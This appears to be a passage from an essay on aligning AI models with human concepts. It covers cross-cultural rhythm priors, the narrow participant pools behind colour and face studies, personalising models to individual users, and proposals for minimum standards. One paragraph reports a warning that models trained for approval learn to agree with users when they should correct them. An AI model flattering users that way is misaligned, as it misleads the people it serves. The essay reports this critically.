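These differences match the music people hear. The 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among dancers from the Malian village of Sagele, and it was prominent in 46% of the excerpts the researchers recorded from the dancers' repertoire. Malian drummers recognised 7:2:3 as "Maraka", a popular dance piece. The results were also repeatable, with an estimated reliability of at least .80 for every group except the two from Botswana, where the researchers had less time.

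A country isn't necessarily the right unit, though. Malian students, musicians and dancers speak nearly the same languages, yet their priors clearly differed. Students from different countries resembled one another more than non-students from those countries did. Students and online participants were closer to American students than the other groups were. Recruiting online in more countries may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

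The choice of group affects predictions too. The researchers used each group's prior to predict how Western musicians had categorized rhythms in an earlier experiment. Priors from American groups, students and players of Western music did better than those from the other groups. A transcription program adjusted to American students might similarly write Maraka's 7:2:3 as the simpler 3:1:1.

Jacoby and colleagues chose groups for their different musical traditions, so their study shows that priors can vary a great deal, but not how much they vary across humanity. Rhythm may also depend more on local experience than some other concepts do. Strawberries, for instance, are much the same colour everywhere, although languages divide up colours differently.

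### Who took part in the other studies?

Most of the human samples that researchers have compared with models, or could compare with them, come from a narrow range of people:

| Study | Participants |
|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, colours | Online workers from any country |
| Harrison and colleagues, chords | Online workers, mostly American and Indian |
| Harrison and colleagues, speech and most face experiments | Online workers in the United States |
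| Mukherjee and colleagues, colour ratings | American undergraduates |
| Huang and colleagues, tones | Native English speakers in the United Kingdom |
| Van Geert and Jacoby, patterns | British participants |

The screening narrowed the range further, because people had to pass a test on English colour words such as "turquoise" and "maroon" to take part in the colour and face experiments. That makes sense for a study of "lavender", but it also limited the international group in the face experiment to people with good English. Harrison and colleagues didn't record ethnicity, for privacy reasons, though they say future studies of facial stereotypes should take it into account.

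When GPT-4's colours differ from these participants', they may be closer to another group's. Huang and colleagues expect their procedure to represent only the population it recruits from, and they argue against imposing one group's terms on another. The tones they sampled from people are a reference for British English, and a model's mismatch with them is weak evidence of how well it would handle politeness in, say, Japanese.

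### Understanding a concept without adopting it

The safest use of the face samples is to check models for stereotypes, in which case a close match on "intelligent" counts against the model. The advice from Harrison and colleagues allows this, but the auditor still has to choose the right group, since a model could be free of American stereotypes but reproduce Indian ones. The auditor also has to check more than averages. *StereoTales* (2026) cites a study with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities, in which language models misrepresented and flattened subgroups even when they matched the average.

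Matching human concepts is more attractive when the aim is to communicate. If a customer asks for lavender paint, the right colour is the one she means. Rane and colleagues propose that people should eventually be able to talk with AI systems as effectively as they talk with one another. This doesn't require identical concepts. In their example, one person thinks of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, and they still understand each other. People also adjust their concepts during a conversation, so a model that can ask "More grey or more pink?" may not need to start with as close a match.

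The same argument applies to faces in some cases. An illustrator who asks for a character that readers will find trustworthy needs a model that knows the stereotype. A bank that asks whether a borrower is trustworthy needs a model that ignores it, because the bank is asking about the borrower and not about people's impressions. Even the illustrator's request carries a risk, because a model that always draws intelligent characters as white men will reinforce that stereotype.

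A model can use people's concepts without adopting them. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane and colleagues describe a method that infers a person's concepts and values together from their actions. A model that used this method could represent that a user believes glasses suggest intelligence, without using that belief in its own judgements of people who wear glasses. The samples would be a target for what the model knows about people, while its own beliefs would be based on other evidence.

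### One person's settings

Another response to disagreement between groups is to match each user separately. Yan and colleagues argue that training data usually carry assumptions about a whole population, and that collecting enough data to retrain a network for each person is often impractical. Asking people directly how common they think each emotion is also works poorly, because their estimates are often inconsistent. *PriorProbe* therefore samples each person's expectations and applies them to the network's output.

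Personalising a network settles whose concept to use, but not whether to use it. If a recruiter's software learned her idea of an intelligent face, it would repeat her prejudices while appearing to give a second opinion. Similarly, suppose a user tends to see anger in unclear faces. A personalised network would correctly predict that she will call a face angry, which could help someone choose a photograph to send her. But if she wanted help reading other people's feelings, the same prediction would confirm her mistake.

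A user might prefer a network that agrees with her. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, warn that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, so models trained for approval learn to agree even when they should correct the user. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a personal setting helps.

### Correcting people's concepts

Kazeev and Phan argue that faithfully representing every group's prejudices doesn't remove bias but "gives bias a menu". They want developers to set a fixed minimum standard and adapt models to people only once the models meet it. Under their proposal, a model should be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It can adapt to local language and conventions, and to differences in values that respect those limits.

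This works well for the easier cases. What counts as "lavender" is a matter of convention, so the model should follow the people who use the word. "This man is untrustworthy" is a claim about a person, and a photograph of his face is poor evidence for it. One objection is that the standard is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it is judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy, for example, is judged against reality.

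That reply doesn't help with "attractive", because no measurement can show that a model is factually wrong to picture attractive people as white. Kazeev and Phan allow local adaptation on questions that no outside benchmark settles, provided that neither answer breaks the minimum standard. A model that pictured attractive people as white would seem to be acceptable by this criterion, although they object to models that reproduce a population's misogyny. Ruling it out would require a principle of fairness that their standard doesn't include.

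Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to fitting models to observed human behaviour before release, whatever the concept. Many of the errors in such data come from who takes part and how they respond, and a larger sample doesn't reduce them. In the rhythm study, for example, testing thousands more American students would probably not have revealed the 7:2:3 peak. Once such errors are in a model's weights, they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Rodemann and colleagues prefer to train models on explicit principles and use observations of people to correct the models afterwards.

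For faces, a rule against judging character from photographs is better than any sample of people's judgments. But developers can't work out what colour lavender is from a principle. They have to learn it from people, and the practical approach is to sample those who will use the model.

With faces, the people who use the model may not be the people it affects. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) criticises alignment research for often treating the problem as one of accuracy, where a model succeeds if it portrays a group as the group understands itself. The face chains don't even show how a group understands itself, because the participants were describing other people. Adding participants would make the estimate of their stereotype more precise, but the people in the pictures would still have no say in how a model portrays them.
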